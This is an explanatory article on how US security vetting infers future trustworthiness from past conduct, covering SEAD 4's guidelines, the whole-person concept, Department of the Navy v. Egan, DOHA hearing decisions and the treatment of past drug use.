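# How security vetting judges future trustworthiness from past conduct and rehabilitation

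## What security vetting decides, and on what information

Security vetting is the process by which a government, or sometimes a private employer, decides whether to trust a person with secrets or sensitive systems. In the United States the usual result is a security clearance, which lets its holder see classified information up to a stated level. Vetting officials cannot know whether an applicant will later sell a document or carelessly lose one, so they can only reason from what the applicant has done so far. The United States publishes both its rules and many of the decisions made under them, so outsiders can follow this reasoning more closely than in other countries.

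American clearances have three levels, based on the harm a leak could cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a reference sheet by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes eligibility for a clearance from access to any particular secret. Eligibility is a judgement about the person, while access also requires a job that calls for the information and a sponsoring agency. Individuals cannot apply on their own.

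### From questionnaire to continuous vetting

The process usually starts with a conditional job offer from an agency or one of its contractors. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about their past, which for clearances has traditionally been Standard Form 86, or SF-86. Its questions cover drug use, mental health, foreign connections and much else. The White House budget office approved a successor, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, in November 2023, and Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024) reported that the old form would soon go. But the switch has been slow. The government collected only a little over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs vetting reform.

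After receiving the questionnaire, the agency first checks databases for credit, citizenship and criminal records. Some agencies then let the person start work on an interim clearance, which they can withdraw at any time. A background investigation follows, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts more than 95 percent of these. The investigator confirms what the applicant wrote, collects records and, for more sensitive posts, interviews people. Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, by a former intelligence official, lists employers, neighbours, friends and family members as possible interviewees.

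The investigator hands the file to an adjudicator, a trained official who judges it against the government's published criteria and decides whether the person is eligible. This step, called adjudication, is where officials reason from past conduct to future trustworthiness. DCSA dominates here too, making 85 percent of federal clearance decisions according to its fact sheet *Personnel Vetting* (2025). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that even the fastest 90 percent of first-time Top Secret cases took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114.

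A favourable decision used to hold until the next full reinvestigation, five to ten years later. Continuous vetting has now taken the place of that cycle. An automated system checks records on people in post for signs of trouble in seven categories:

- terrorism
- foreign travel
- suspicious financial activity
- criminal activity
- credit
- public records
- information specific to the person's agency or eligibility

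People in post must also report certain changes in their own lives, and worrying behaviour by colleagues. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. For contractors, DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) replaced them with a fresh questionnaire every five years, on either the new form or the SF-86.

Walsh and colleagues write that continuous vetting now covers every federal employee, contractor and member of the armed services, but the Performance Accountability Council put coverage at 78 percent in the spring of 2026 and does not expect full enrolment until September 2028. The council plans to close the gap mainly by adding people in public-trust and low-risk posts, which carry no access to secrets, so the system probably covers most clearance holders already.

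### When the government doubts an applicant

A person has a right to contest any concerns that the adjudicator cannot resolve. Executive Order 12968, the 1995 presidential order behind the present system, entitles anyone an agency turns down to a written explanation, the supporting documents and a hearing. The procedure varies by agency. The best documented is for employees of defence contractors, under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992).

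On that route, DCSA sends the applicant a statement of reasons, which lists numbered allegations and the criterion each falls under. The applicant admits or denies each allegation and can ask for either a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) or a decision based on the written record. At a hearing, the judge hears testimony, weighs the exhibits and then writes a reasoned opinion. The losing side may appeal to DOHA's appeal board, which reviews the judge's decision for errors and accepts no new evidence.

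Cases take long enough for an applicant's life to change, so the judge weighs what he did after filing as well as what he put on the form. In one case that reached DOHA, the applicant certified his questionnaire in November 2024, and the judge closed the record in March 2026. In another, the applicant filed in October 2023 and answered written questions from DOHA in February 2025, and the allegations against him extended to September 2025.

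DOHA publishes its decisions with the names removed, and these are the main source on how adjudicators reason. They are a skewed sample, because every case involves someone the government already doubted, and the many routine approvals come with no written reasoning.

### Ten qualities, one of them checkable

Executive Order 12968, signed by President Bill Clinton in August 1995, set up a single personnel security programme for the whole federal government and listed what adjudicators should look for. It calls for evidence that "affirmatively indicates" ten things: United States citizenship, loyalty to the country, strength of character, trustworthiness, honesty, reliability, discretion, sound judgement, freedom from conflicting loyalties and potential for coercion, and willingness and ability to follow security rules.

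In 2011 a team working for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reviewed the criteria that adjudicators then used. It observed that an official can verify citizenship directly from a document but has to infer the other nine qualities on this list from conduct presumed to reflect them. No record shows a person's discretion, for example, so the official relies on records of debts, arrests, security violations and jobs that ended badly, and on the applicant's own account.

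The reviewers acknowledged that the nine qualities are abstractions, and that two reasonable people could disagree about whether an applicant has them. They said detailed criteria were meant to replace these subjective judgements with observations of concrete behaviour. This makes decisions more uniform, but leaves open whether the behaviour reveals the quality and whether the quality keeps secrets safe. The reviewers did not expect adjudication to be perfect, and saw it as one layer of security, backed up by other measures and counterintelligence.

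### How SEAD 4 is built

The current criteria are in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which the Director of National Intelligence signed in December 2016 and which took effect on 8 June 2017. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprinted it in full. SEAD 4 binds every executive agency that decides eligibility, and it covers civilian staff, military personnel and contractors. It applies both to access to classified information and to "sensitive positions", meaning posts whose occupants could do material harm to national security even without such access. It does not apply to the President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices or federal judges appointed by the President.

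SEAD 4 sorts the possible concerns under 13 lettered headings, the guidelines:

| Guideline | Subject |
|---|---|
| A | Allegiance to the United States |
| B | Foreign influence |
| C | Foreign preference |
| D | Sexual behaviour |
| E | Personal conduct |
| F | Financial considerations |
| G | Alcohol consumption |
| H | Drug involvement and substance misuse |
| I | Psychological conditions |
| J | Criminal conduct |
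| K | Handling protected information |
| L | Outside activities |
| M | Use of information technology |

Each guideline begins by briefly stating why its subject matters to security. It then lists disqualifying conditions, which are facts that raise the concern, and mitigating conditions, which are facts that can resolve it. Under Guideline B, for example, contact with a foreign relative is a disqualifying condition if it creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation. A mitigating condition applies if the contact is so casual and infrequent that it is unlikely to give anyone leverage. Despite the name, a disqualifying condition seldom disqualifies someone on its own. With a few exceptions set by statute, it raises a concern that the adjudicator must then resolve.

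The adjudicator judges a case under the whole-person concept. SEAD 4 defines this as carefully weighing many variables over a sufficient period of a person's life to reach an affirmative finding that the person is an acceptable security risk. Adjudicators consider all available and reliable information, past and present, favourable and unfavourable. The directive lists nine factors for judging conduct, including how recent it was and how likely it is to recur. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) tells applicants that adjudicators look for patterns, context and change over time rather than focusing on a single event.

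SEAD 4 is a little stricter than that description suggests. An agency can refuse an application under a single guideline, even if the conduct is neither recent nor part of a pattern. Several lesser matters can also justify refusal if together they suggest poor judgement or unstable behaviour. Despite the whole-person concept, an agency that finds serious and reliable adverse information may stop investigating at that point. It may grant eligibility only if doing so is "clearly consistent" with the interests of the United States, and the adjudicator must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Besides outright approval or refusal, the adjudicator can recommend approval with a warning about future incidents, or approval with an exception where specific measures can manage the risk.

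Most of the information used in vetting comes first from the applicant. SEAD 4 acknowledges that the process relies on people to supply the relevant facts about themselves, and it therefore treats deliberate falsification as a serious concern in its own right.

### From exclusion lists to common guidelines

Judging people by what is wrong with their record predates these rules. President Eisenhower's *Executive Order 10450* (1953) required federal employees to be reliable, trustworthy, of good conduct and character, and completely loyal. It listed factors that cast doubt on a person's fitness, and in practice officials treated the absence of those factors as proof of fitness. Executive Order 12968 reversed the test in 1995 by requiring positive evidence, and in 1997 the government issued the first guidelines common to all its agencies. The ODNI reviewers pointed out that the 1997 guidelines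 introduced the whole-person concept, but that the basic question was still whether anything in a person's background ruled them out. A 2005 revision put less emphasis on negatives but kept the same structure.

ClearanceJobs' *New Security Clearance Criteria Released SEAD 4* (2017) reports that the intelligence agencies adopted a variant of the guidelines for their most closely held material in 2008, with a quite different Guideline C, and that ODNI then spent eight years studying how to reconcile the versions. The 2011 review, which was part of that effort, judged the existing structure sound but proposed some changes to it, including a fourteenth guideline for people who lie to or obstruct the vetting process. SEAD 4 has no such guideline and kept falsification under Guideline E. When the Department of Energy adopted the new text, it found no substantive difference from the old and expected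 the same decisions under either. The department had a reason to play down the change, since it was explaining why it had skipped public consultation, but the two versions are close enough that research and rulings from before 2017 remain relevant. Guideline A also still works by exclusion, stating that there is "no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators.

As of December 2026, SEAD 4 has not been amended or replaced. A DOHA judge applied it to a statement of reasons that DCSA issued in February 2026. When the federal government moved medical marijuana to a less restrictive legal schedule that spring, the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026) warned that the guidelines had not changed and that clearance holders still could not use the drug. The Department of Energy deleted its reprint of SEAD 4 from its regulations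 in 2024, but the directive still binds the department.

### Three positions on the inference

Nine of the ten qualities, then, rest on an inference from conduct, and people disagree over how far to trust it. Adjudicators and the officials who wrote their rules judge character from conduct, so they think a person who has broken one set of obligations has given some reason to expect trouble with another, even if the two have little in common. Some critics would count only conduct that has a nexus, a link between what the person did and some way in which security could suffer. Others doubt both kinds of forecast and would rely on watching people in post, when warning signs are more recent and the person actually has access to secrets. SEAD 4 rejects oversight as a substitute for character, stating that no amount of it can replace the self-discipline and integrity of the person who holds the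 secrets.

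## The adjudicators' case for judging character from past conduct

Adjudicators judge character from past conduct because they have little other evidence. Most first-time applicants have never handled classified information, so there is no record of how well they protect it. Their promises don't help much, since a careless or disloyal applicant would make the same ones. But investigators can check how someone behaved when he had rules to follow and a reason to ignore them, and that record is hard to fake.

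In 2011, the ODNI reviewers described adjudication as estimating how likely a person is to attract foreign intelligence agents, disclose classified information deliberately or by accident, or otherwise compromise national security.

### From an act to a forecast

Suppose an applicant once copied his employer's confidential files onto a personal laptop, against company rules. An adjudicator who counts this against him is reasoning in three steps:

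1. The act shows a trait, such as poor judgement, weak self-control or a willingness to ignore inconvenient rules.
2. The applicant still has that trait.
3. The trait will show itself again when he handles secrets.

SEAD 4, which the Department of Energy reprinted, uses this reasoning in several places. Its guideline on crime says that criminal activity "by its very nature" calls into question whether a person is able or willing to follow rules. SEAD 4 also says that lying to investigators "may be predictive" of how someone will protect national security.

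Any of the steps can fail. The applicant's manager may have told the whole team to copy files, in which case the act is better evidence of the manager's character than of the applicant's. The applicant may have changed since. Or the trait may be narrow, and someone careless with company files may be careful with military ones. These doubts compound, so if an adjudicator is 70 percent confident of each of the three steps, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent.

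A defender of the method can accept that figure. The adjudicator only has to show that the risk is higher than the government should take, not that the applicant will probably leak something. If a leak would be disastrous, a one-in-three chance that the applicant still disregards rules, and would do so with secrets, is a good reason for caution.

The nature of the work also supports the third step. Protecting secrets consists largely of dull routines that nobody watches, such as locking a safe, signing a log or leaving a phone outside the room. Skipping one usually has no consequences. The government therefore needs people who follow rules even when they see no point in them, and a history of breaking such rules is some evidence that a person won't follow them. A later section covers research on how well that evidence predicts actual breaches.

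### The nine whole-person factors

SEAD 4 gives adjudicators nine factors for evaluating conduct, and DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* presents them as making up the whole-person concept. Neither document ranks or weights them. Most of them make sense as checks on one of the three steps.

Four factors help adjudicators decide whether the act reveals a trait. The *nature, extent and seriousness* of the conduct matter because a grave breach is harder to dismiss as a slip. The *circumstances*, including whether the person knew what he was taking part in, help show whether he defied a rule or was ignorant of it. *Voluntariness* matters because someone who acted under orders or threats has revealed less about himself. *Motivation* matters because an employee who copied a file to sell it is a much greater risk than one who broke the same rule to finish his work at home.

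Three more factors concern whether the trait has lasted. *Frequency and recency* help adjudicators tell a habit from a lapse, and a recent act leaves less time for the person to have changed. *Age and maturity* at the time count because people often outgrow what they did at 17. *Rehabilitation and other permanent behavioural changes* are direct evidence that the trait has gone.

Unlike the other factors, the *likelihood of continuation or recurrence* is the forecast itself. An adjudicator can only estimate it from them, so listing it beside them adds no evidence, though it does remind the adjudicator what the other factors are for.

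The remaining consideration, the *potential for pressure, coercion, exploitation or duress*, doesn't depend on bad character. A reliable person with a damaging secret can still be blackmailed. This came up in the DOHA Appeal Board's *ISCR Case No. 25-00026* (2026), about a man who had sexually assaulted his young adopted sister several times when he was 16 and 17. He had completed treatment and probation, the court had expunged his record, and a hearing judge had granted him a clearance. The board reversed the judge's decision. It noted that his girlfriend, friends and colleagues did not know the extent of what he had done, and it held that the judge had played down the assaults and failed to explain which mitigating conditions applied. The board wrote that a judge must weigh the whole of a person's conduct and circumstances together, not "in a piecemeal manner".

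### Who has to prove what

The "clearly consistent" test is stricter than the one in an ordinary civil case, where a party wins if its account is even slightly more probable than the other side's. An applicant for a clearance can have the more probable account and still lose, because the decision-maker needs to be confident about him.

In a DOHA case, the government must first support its allegations with substantial evidence, which Jones, quoting the definition in *DOHA Hearings*, a guide for applicants, gives as "more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance". Once a concern arises, the burden of proof shifts to the applicant, who has to persuade the judge that he has answered it. Administrative judge Eric Price, in *ISCR Case No. 22-02555* (2026), described a "strong presumption" against granting or keeping a clearance from that point on. Any doubt the judge still has at the end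 counts against the applicant.

The best defence of putting the burden on the applicant is that he knows the most about his own life and can usually document it easily. In the case before Price, it mattered how long the applicant had been off work with COVID-19. Price said he would like to see documents, and the applicant replied that he could probably send emails or time sheets, but he never did. The burden is harder on people whose old employers have closed or whose witnesses have moved away, and they lose for lack of evidence, whatever the truth about them.

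Britain and Australia have similar rules on doubt and honesty. Under Britain's published vetting policy, people cannot do work vital to the state if their dishonesty or lack of integrity throws doubt on their reliability. Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework requires vetting officers to assess honesty alongside traits such as maturity and loyalty, and to resolve any doubt in the national interest.

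### Why a small risk can be enough

The case for such a demanding standard is that clearing an unreliable applicant can do more harm than refusing a reliable one. A wrong refusal loses the government a useful employee, but a wrong clearance may expose a weapons design or get an agent killed. A simple formula captures this reasoning, though SEAD 4 doesn't contain one.

Let B be the value of a good hire, C the cost of a breach, and p the chance that this applicant will commit one. Clearing him brings in B with probability 1 − p and costs C with probability p, so it is worth (1 − p)B − pC on average. Refusing him is worth nothing either way. Clearing him is therefore the better choice only when (1 − p)B is greater than pC, which rearranges to:

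**p < B / (B + C)**

As an invented example, suppose a good hire brings 1 unit of benefit and a breach does 999 units of harm. The threshold for refusal is then a 1 in 1,000 chance of a breach. Suppose also that 2 in every 1,000 applicants with a certain kind of record go on to commit a breach. Clearing 1,000 of them would bring 998 units of benefit and 1,998 of harm, a net loss of 1,000, so the government should refuse them all, even though 998 would never have done any harm. If a breach did only 99 units of harm, the threshold would be 1 in 100, and clearing the same 1,000 people would produce a net gain of 800.

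An adjudicator can think an applicant is almost certainly harmless and still be right to refuse him, because even a very low risk can justify refusal. This is the strongest point in favour of judging applicants by past conduct. The method only needs to move some applicants' estimated risk from just below a very low threshold to just above it, which it can do without predicting breaches well.

The formula also gives some support to the rule about doubt. If the threshold is 0.1 percent and the adjudicator thinks an applicant's risk is equally likely to be 0.05 percent or 0.5 percent, the average is 0.275 percent, well over the threshold. A risk can't fall below zero but can be many times the threshold, so uncertainty about a person tends to push the average up.

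The actual rules differ from the formula in several ways, though. Adjudicators do not normally consider how useful the applicant would be. B counts only when an agency grants a waiver, an exception for people whose records would normally rule them out, and then the benefit must "clearly" outweigh the concern. C should vary with the clearance level, since by definition a Top Secret leak does far more damage than a Confidential one. But SEAD 4 has one set of criteria for every level, and under the Department of Defense's contractor rules a refusal bars the applicant from all levels.

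The formula also leaves out the harm to people the government wrongly refuses, who may lose a job or a career. If W is that harm, the threshold rises to (B + W) / (B + W + C). With B at 1, C at 999 and W at 9, the threshold is almost 1 in 100, and the applicants with a risk of 2 in 1,000 would all get their clearances. None of the nine factors covers this harm. Even if adjudicators and their critics agreed fully about the risk, much of their disagreement could remain, because the critics put a higher value on W.

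### *Department of the Navy v. Egan*

The Supreme Court endorsed this way of thinking in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), still the leading American case on clearances. Thomas Egan started work in November 1981 as a labourer at a Navy facility in Bremerton, Washington, that repaired and resupplied nuclear-armed Trident submarines. The Navy classed every job there as sensitive. Egan became a labourer leader the following April, but the Navy kept him off the submarines while it looked into his background.

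In February 1983 the Navy told Egan that it intended to deny him a clearance. It cited his convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, and two earlier convictions for carrying a loaded firearm that he had left off his job application. It also cited his statements that he had had drinking problems and had spent the last 28 days of a sentence in an alcohol rehabilitation programme. Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society, that he had not understood the form to cover convictions more than seven years old, and that alcohol had not been a problem for three years. His supervisors vouched for him, but the Navy refused the clearance. It had no non-sensitive job to move him to, so it dismissed him in July.

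Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. A board official ruled in his favour because the Navy had not shown that it properly weighed his conduct against national security. The full board then decided it had no power to examine the reasons for a clearance decision. A federal appeals court disagreed, but the Supreme Court sided with the Navy by five votes to three.

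Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, said that no one has a right to a clearance. He described the decision as "only an attempt to predict his possible future behavior", not a verdict on the person's character. He wrote that this "predictive judgment" belongs to the agencies that have to protect the information, since an outside body can't say how much error is acceptable. He also saw a conflict between the board's standard, which would have upheld a refusal only if most of the evidence supported it, and the "clearly consistent" test, under which decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials". The board could not review the Navy's judgment of Egan, but it could still check whether the Navy had in fact denied the clearance, whether it had followed the required procedures and whether it could have transferred him to another job.

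Blackmun's account partly supports the adjudicators' case. If a refusal is a forecast and not a punishment, the government does not have to prove anyone guilty. But in arguing for deference to the agencies, he also quoted an earlier court's description of clearance decisions as "an inexact science at best". If nobody can forecast well, outsiders have little to contribute, but the agencies also have a weaker claim to expertise. He cited no evidence that their forecasts were accurate.

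Justice Byron White objected in dissent that the ruling left employees unable to challenge refusals based on false allegations or on reasons with no "rational nexus" to national security. He thought the ruling was unnecessary because Congress had already created a separate procedure for security dismissals, with a hearing inside the agency, and because he expected the board to defer to agencies anyway.

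Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a report for the Law Library of Congress, pointed out that the case was originally about what Congress had intended in a statute, although officials have since cited it to support broad and even unchecked presidential power. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, has applied the case's "predictive judgment" reasoning to job applicants who sued for discrimination. In April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026), another appeals court relied on *Egan* in ruling against a man who said that his clearance had stalled in retaliation for an earlier discrimination complaint. Contractors have DOHA's hearings, but those take place within the Department of Defense, and courts seldom examine whether an adjudicator's forecast made sense.

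### Rule violations as the best case

The adjudicators' reasoning is most convincing when an applicant has already broken the rules for protecting information. The third step then needs hardly any argument, because the past act is nearly the same as the one adjudicators fear.

Guideline K covers both deliberate and negligent failures to protect information, including a company's proprietary information as well as government secrets. Its disqualifying conditions run from disclosing material to unauthorised people, through storing it in the wrong place, to "any failure to comply" with the rules for protecting it. Guideline M covers computer systems. It includes breaking into a system, altering data without permission, and adding or removing software or devices against the rules. The mitigating conditions overlap but are not identical:

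| Subject | Guideline K | Guideline M |
|---|---|---|
| Time and circumstances | Long ago, infrequent or in unusual circumstances, and unlikely to recur | Long ago or in unusual circumstances, and unlikely to recur |
| Training | Poor training or unclear instructions caused the violation | Same |
| Accident | Inadvertent, promptly reported, no evidence of compromise and no pattern | Inadvertent, with a prompt effort to correct it and notify the right people |
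| Response to correction | Responded well to counselling or retraining and now has a positive attitude to security | No equivalent |
| Efficiency | No equivalent | Minor, and done solely to help the organisation work efficiently |

As the last row shows, an adjudicator can excuse a small shortcut on a computer system if the employee took it only to get the job done, but Guideline K has no such excuse. That stricter approach fits the idea that people who hold secrets must follow the rules even when the rules make their work harder.

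DOHA's judges are particularly sceptical of claimed reform in these cases. Once the government has shown a security violation, the applicant has a "very heavy burden" in mitigating it, a phrase Price took from the DOHA Appeal Board's *ISCR Case No. 14-05127* (2016). One reason, given in a 1998 DOHA appeal decision, is that people with access to classified information are in a fiduciary relationship with the government. They hold the information in trust, and a deliberate violation breaches that trust. This argument is partly about duty rather than prediction. Someone can betray a trust and pose no further risk, and on the *Egan* view only the further risk should count.

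Price's case, decided in May 2026, shows how the conditions work in practice. The applicant was a cybersecurity specialist who had held a clearance since 2008. In 2020 he was the security manager for information systems in a military programme office when his superiors also made him "media custodian" for a highly restricted facility. He protested but took the job. He had to number every incoming disc, record who received it and why, and track it until it was destroyed. When security staff took over these duties in early 2021, they found no log for the 11 months or more that he had been in charge.

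The DOHA Appeal Board's *ISCR Case No. 22-02555* (2026) describes how the applicant who brought the appeal had changed his story about missing logs. He said that hard drive failures had destroyed the logs, that he had rebuilt them and handed them over, and that security staff who denied receiving them were lying. He had written that the second failure happened while he was out sick, then testified that he was there, with a colleague sitting next to him. On the third day of the hearing he admitted that he had never rebuilt the log and had handed over only scanned forms for individual data transfers.

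The applicant had a serious case. Two of his managers said that a security officer had targeted him, and Price accepted that security staff had kept him from auditing some of the safes. There was no evidence that any secret had got out, and he had since held a clearance for five years without another incident. Price nevertheless found that none of the Guideline K mitigating conditions fully applied to the missing log. The conduct was old, but the applicant had not accepted responsibility for it. He had received no formal training as custodian, but he was experienced and the instructions were clear. He said he was willing to retrain, but he kept blaming other people. Price added that he would have refused the clearance over the log alone.

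Price decided six of the 12 allegations in the applicant's favour. One concerned a Bluetooth-enabled wallet that the applicant had accidentally carried into the facility. He had reported it promptly and taken responsibility, and Price held that the incident was mitigated and cast no doubt on him.

A critic could fairly complain that Price gave too little weight to the applicant's five clean years with a clearance, which look like better evidence about handling secrets than anything an applicant says at a hearing. But the false testimony was itself recent conduct. Price had watched the man mislead him in December 2024, so he was no longer inferring a trait only from events in 2020. The refusal to accept responsibility is weaker evidence, since an applicant who sincerely believes he did nothing wrong will look just as unreformed.

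A second case, *ISCR Case No. 24-01547* (Borgstrom, 2025), leaves less room for argument. The applicant worked in security for a defence contractor and had to check above the ceilings of seven secure rooms every month. Shortly before an audit in 2023, he filled in months of missing log entries with guessed dates. His employer compared 119 logged or required checks with badge, alarm and payroll records and concluded that he had done 51, had not done 65 that the logs showed as complete, and had missed 3 altogether. For 46 of the entries, he had been teleworking or not scheduled to work at all. He insisted that he had done the checks and only neglected the paperwork. The judge, Borgstrom, refused him a clearance. On appeal he described his personal growth since then, but the DOHA Appeal Board affirmed the refusal in November 2025 because he had not identified any error by the judge.

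Some applicants do meet the heavy burden. In *ISCR Case No. 24-01079*, Gales (2025) found that an applicant had mitigated concerns about both handling protected information and personal conduct. Another DOHA judge granted a clearance in May 2025 despite concerns under Guidelines E, K and M. Even in *ISCR Case No. 14-05127*, the case behind the phrase "very heavy burden", the hearing judge, Loughran (2016), held that the applicant had mitigated the concerns under K and M, but refused him a clearance because of his personal conduct.

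## What past drug use is taken to show

Smoking marijuana on a weekend doesn't involve mishandling secrets, so an adjudicator who counts it against someone needs a reason to connect the two. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), the rules in SEAD 4, give two reasons under Guideline H: drug use may cause "physical or psychological impairment", and illegal use "raises questions about a person's ability or willingness to comply with laws".

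The inferences about impairment and rule-breaking can each hold without the other. Impairment depends on the drug, the dose and the user, whether or not the drug is legal, while illegal use breaks a rule even if the drug has no effect. The ODNI reviewers illustrated the difference in 2011 by comparing cocaine with alcohol. They wrote that possessing cocaine is always a security issue, even if the owner never uses it, while an adult's possession of a bottle of scotch never is. Accordingly, Guideline G covers only excessive drinking and the trouble it causes, while Guideline H covers any illegal drug use.

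Besides illegal drug use, Guideline H covers people who misuse prescription medicines or take some other substance for an effect it was never meant to have.

### The disqualifying conditions

Guideline H has seven disqualifying conditions. SEAD 4 doesn't assign them to one inference or the other, but most of them lean one way.

| Disqualifying condition | Inference it mainly supports |
|---|---|
| Any substance misuse | Both |
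| A positive test for an illegal drug | Both |
| Illegal possession, including growing, buying or selling a drug, or owning paraphernalia | Rule-breaking |
| A professional's diagnosis of substance use disorder | Impairment |
| Failure to complete a prescribed treatment programme | Both |
| Illegal use while holding access to secrets or a sensitive post | Rule-breaking |
| Stated intent to continue, or failure to commit "clearly and convincingly" to stopping | Rule-breaking |

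Smoking a single marijuana cigarette, however long ago, meets the first condition, so nearly every applicant who has ever tried an illegal drug has something to explain.

Drug use while holding a clearance is more serious because the person has already accepted the rule against it. *ISCR Case No. 24-02231* (Wesley, 2026) concerned a former airman who had used marijuana between 2017 and 2019 while in a post that required a clearance. He failed a random test in January 2019, told an Air Force investigator that he had bought three ready-rolled joints at a dispensary, and lost his rank and then his career. In 2023 he failed another random test, this time for a civilian employer, and suggested that he might have breathed in someone else's smoke. Wesley refused him a clearance, partly over a drink-driving case. The drug findings were serious too, because the punishment for the first failed test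 had not prevented a second.

Ignorance of the rule should weaken the inference from past drug use, and at least one judge has thought so. In a case that DOHA's appeal board reviewed, the hearing judge excused an applicant's drug use partly because nothing in the record showed that the applicant had thought it a problem at the time. The government appealed, arguing in part that the judge should have applied the condition on drug use while holding access.

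Unlike the others, the last condition concerns what a person plans to do. Someone who took mushrooms once, years ago, meets it if he tells an investigator that he might take them again. The evidence usually comes from the applicant's own statements, so the condition disadvantages candid people most.

### Five questions about occasional use

Most people who use drugs never develop a disorder. The ODNI reviewers cited a 2009 national survey in which 118.7 million Americans, nearly half of everyone aged 12 or over, had ever tried an illegal drug, but only 21.8 million had done so in the past month. About a third of current users met the criteria for abuse or dependence. For everyone else, an adjudicator has no diagnosis to rely on, and the reviewers suggested five things to ask about instead.

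A cleared person might let a secret slip while using amphetamines, which make users talkative and impair their judgement. The reviewers thought marijuana's euphoria and confusion were probably less of a risk.

The significance of past use depends partly on how likely it is to escalate. Fewer than two in ten drinkers abuse alcohol, so the fact that someone drinks is almost worthless as evidence by itself. An occasional cocaine user has a higher risk of becoming an abuser.

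Substance use can also lead to other trouble, usually unintended. Drinking can lead to drunk driving, for example, and American police made 1.4 million arrests for driving under the influence in 2009. With illegal drugs, the supplier also knows something damaging about a person with access to secrets, and could use it as leverage. That concern has little to do with either of Guideline H's two inferences.

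Risk depends partly on the pattern of use. Someone who drinks a glass of wine with dinner every night for two weeks poses a different risk from someone who drinks all 14 glasses in two hours. Similarly, someone who uses cocaine infrequently but binges may have a very serious problem.

The judgment depends partly on why the person uses drugs, which may be for pleasure, to go along with friends, or to cope with a problem. Going along with friends is easier to excuse at 18 than at 28. If the person uses drugs to cope, the adjudicator should look for the underlying problem.

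The reviewers said this discussion would leave the law aside, but they returned to it under the fifth question. For someone who uses a drug purely for pleasure, they asked whether the likely consequences outweigh the enjoyment. If they don't, the reviewers considered the person's judgment reasonable and the drug use irrelevant. They wrote that someone who takes an illegal drug twice a year is unlikely to damage his health but is risking prosecution, and that ignoring that risk suggests "at least a degree of impaired judgment".

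That argument is about prudence rather than obedience. If the police stop arresting people for using a drug, using it becomes less imprudent, even if the law doesn't change. Someone who buys marijuana at a licensed shop, in a state where millions of others do the same, runs almost no risk of prosecution, so by the reviewers' own test his judgement may be sound. People who hold clearances still show poor judgement by that test, because they are risking their jobs.

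### The ban on current users

The Bond Amendment of 2008 (50 U.S.C. § 3343) prohibits the head of an agency from granting or renewing a clearance for anyone who "is an unlawful user of a controlled substance or an addict", so adjudicators cannot use their discretion to clear such a person. The ban applies at every clearance level. SEAD 4 extends it to sensitive positions and allows no waivers.

The same law also disqualifies people who have served at least a year in prison on a sentence of more than a year, people with a dishonourable discharge and people an authority has found mentally incompetent. These three rules apply only to access to the most closely held material, and an agency can waive them. An agency could therefore in principle admit someone who served five years for robbery to a special access programme, but it could not give even a Confidential clearance to someone who currently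 smokes marijuana at weekends.

The ban applies to anyone who "is" an unlawful user. It does not cover former users, whose cases adjudicators weigh like any other. But neither the statute nor SEAD 4 defines an "unlawful user" or says when a current user becomes a former one. The Department of Energy has written its own test. Under it, use need not have happened within the last few days or weeks, so long as it was recent enough to show that the person is "actively engaged in such conduct". The department also counts as an unlawful user anyone who has "lost the power of self-control" over the drug.

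In *Case No. PSH-26-0029*, one of the department's own hearing decisions, Rotman (2026) stretched that test a long way. A contractor's employee who held a clearance had signed an acknowledgement in 2022 that he could lose his clearance for involvement with illegal drugs. He failed a random drug test on 16 September 2025. He said he had smoked marijuana once in his life, two days before the test, alone in his backyard, while under stress from work and his upcoming wedding. By the hearing, about six months later, he had passed five urine drug tests.

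Rotman didn't believe the man had used only once. The man's best friend had testified that he thought the man had smoked at college, and the man himself admitted that he would never have reported the use if the test had not caught him. Rotman also found the timing suspicious, and a rough calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose a single use is detectable for 3 days, and a person is tested once, on a random day in a period of 1,000 days. The test has a 0.3 percent chance of detecting use by someone who used once, but about a 43 percent chance for someone who uses once a week, who would test positive on three days out of seven. Even if one-time users outnumbered weekly users by ten to one, about 93 percent of the positive tests would come from weekly users. The rest would come from people who had used only once, and they would have no good way to prove it.

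Rotman's handling of the Bond Amendment is less convincing. He held that even if the man's story were true, he had "lost the power of self-control" by deciding to buy marijuana despite the known risks, and that this alone made him an unlawful user. Yet a few pages earlier Rotman had counted it against the man that the act was "premeditated" and that he had taken care to hide it. It is hard to see how one decision could be both premeditated and a loss of self-control. On Rotman's reading, almost anyone who knowingly breaks the rule once has lost self-control, which leaves little distinction between the absolute ban on current users and the discretionary judgement of past ones.

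### Why there is no fixed waiting period

SEAD 4 sets no minimum period of abstinence for past users. Time matters under the mitigating conditions, which the next section covers, but adjudicators have to judge each case on its merits. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00953*, Foreman (2026) gave the usual justification that the guidelines are "not inflexible rules of law" because human behaviour is complicated.

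A rule requiring 12 months without drug use would reject an applicant who tried marijuana at a party eight months ago but accept one who bought cocaine every week for ten years and stopped 13 months ago. Judging each history individually can avoid this result, but then nobody can tell applicants how long to wait, and two judges may reasonably disagree about the same history.

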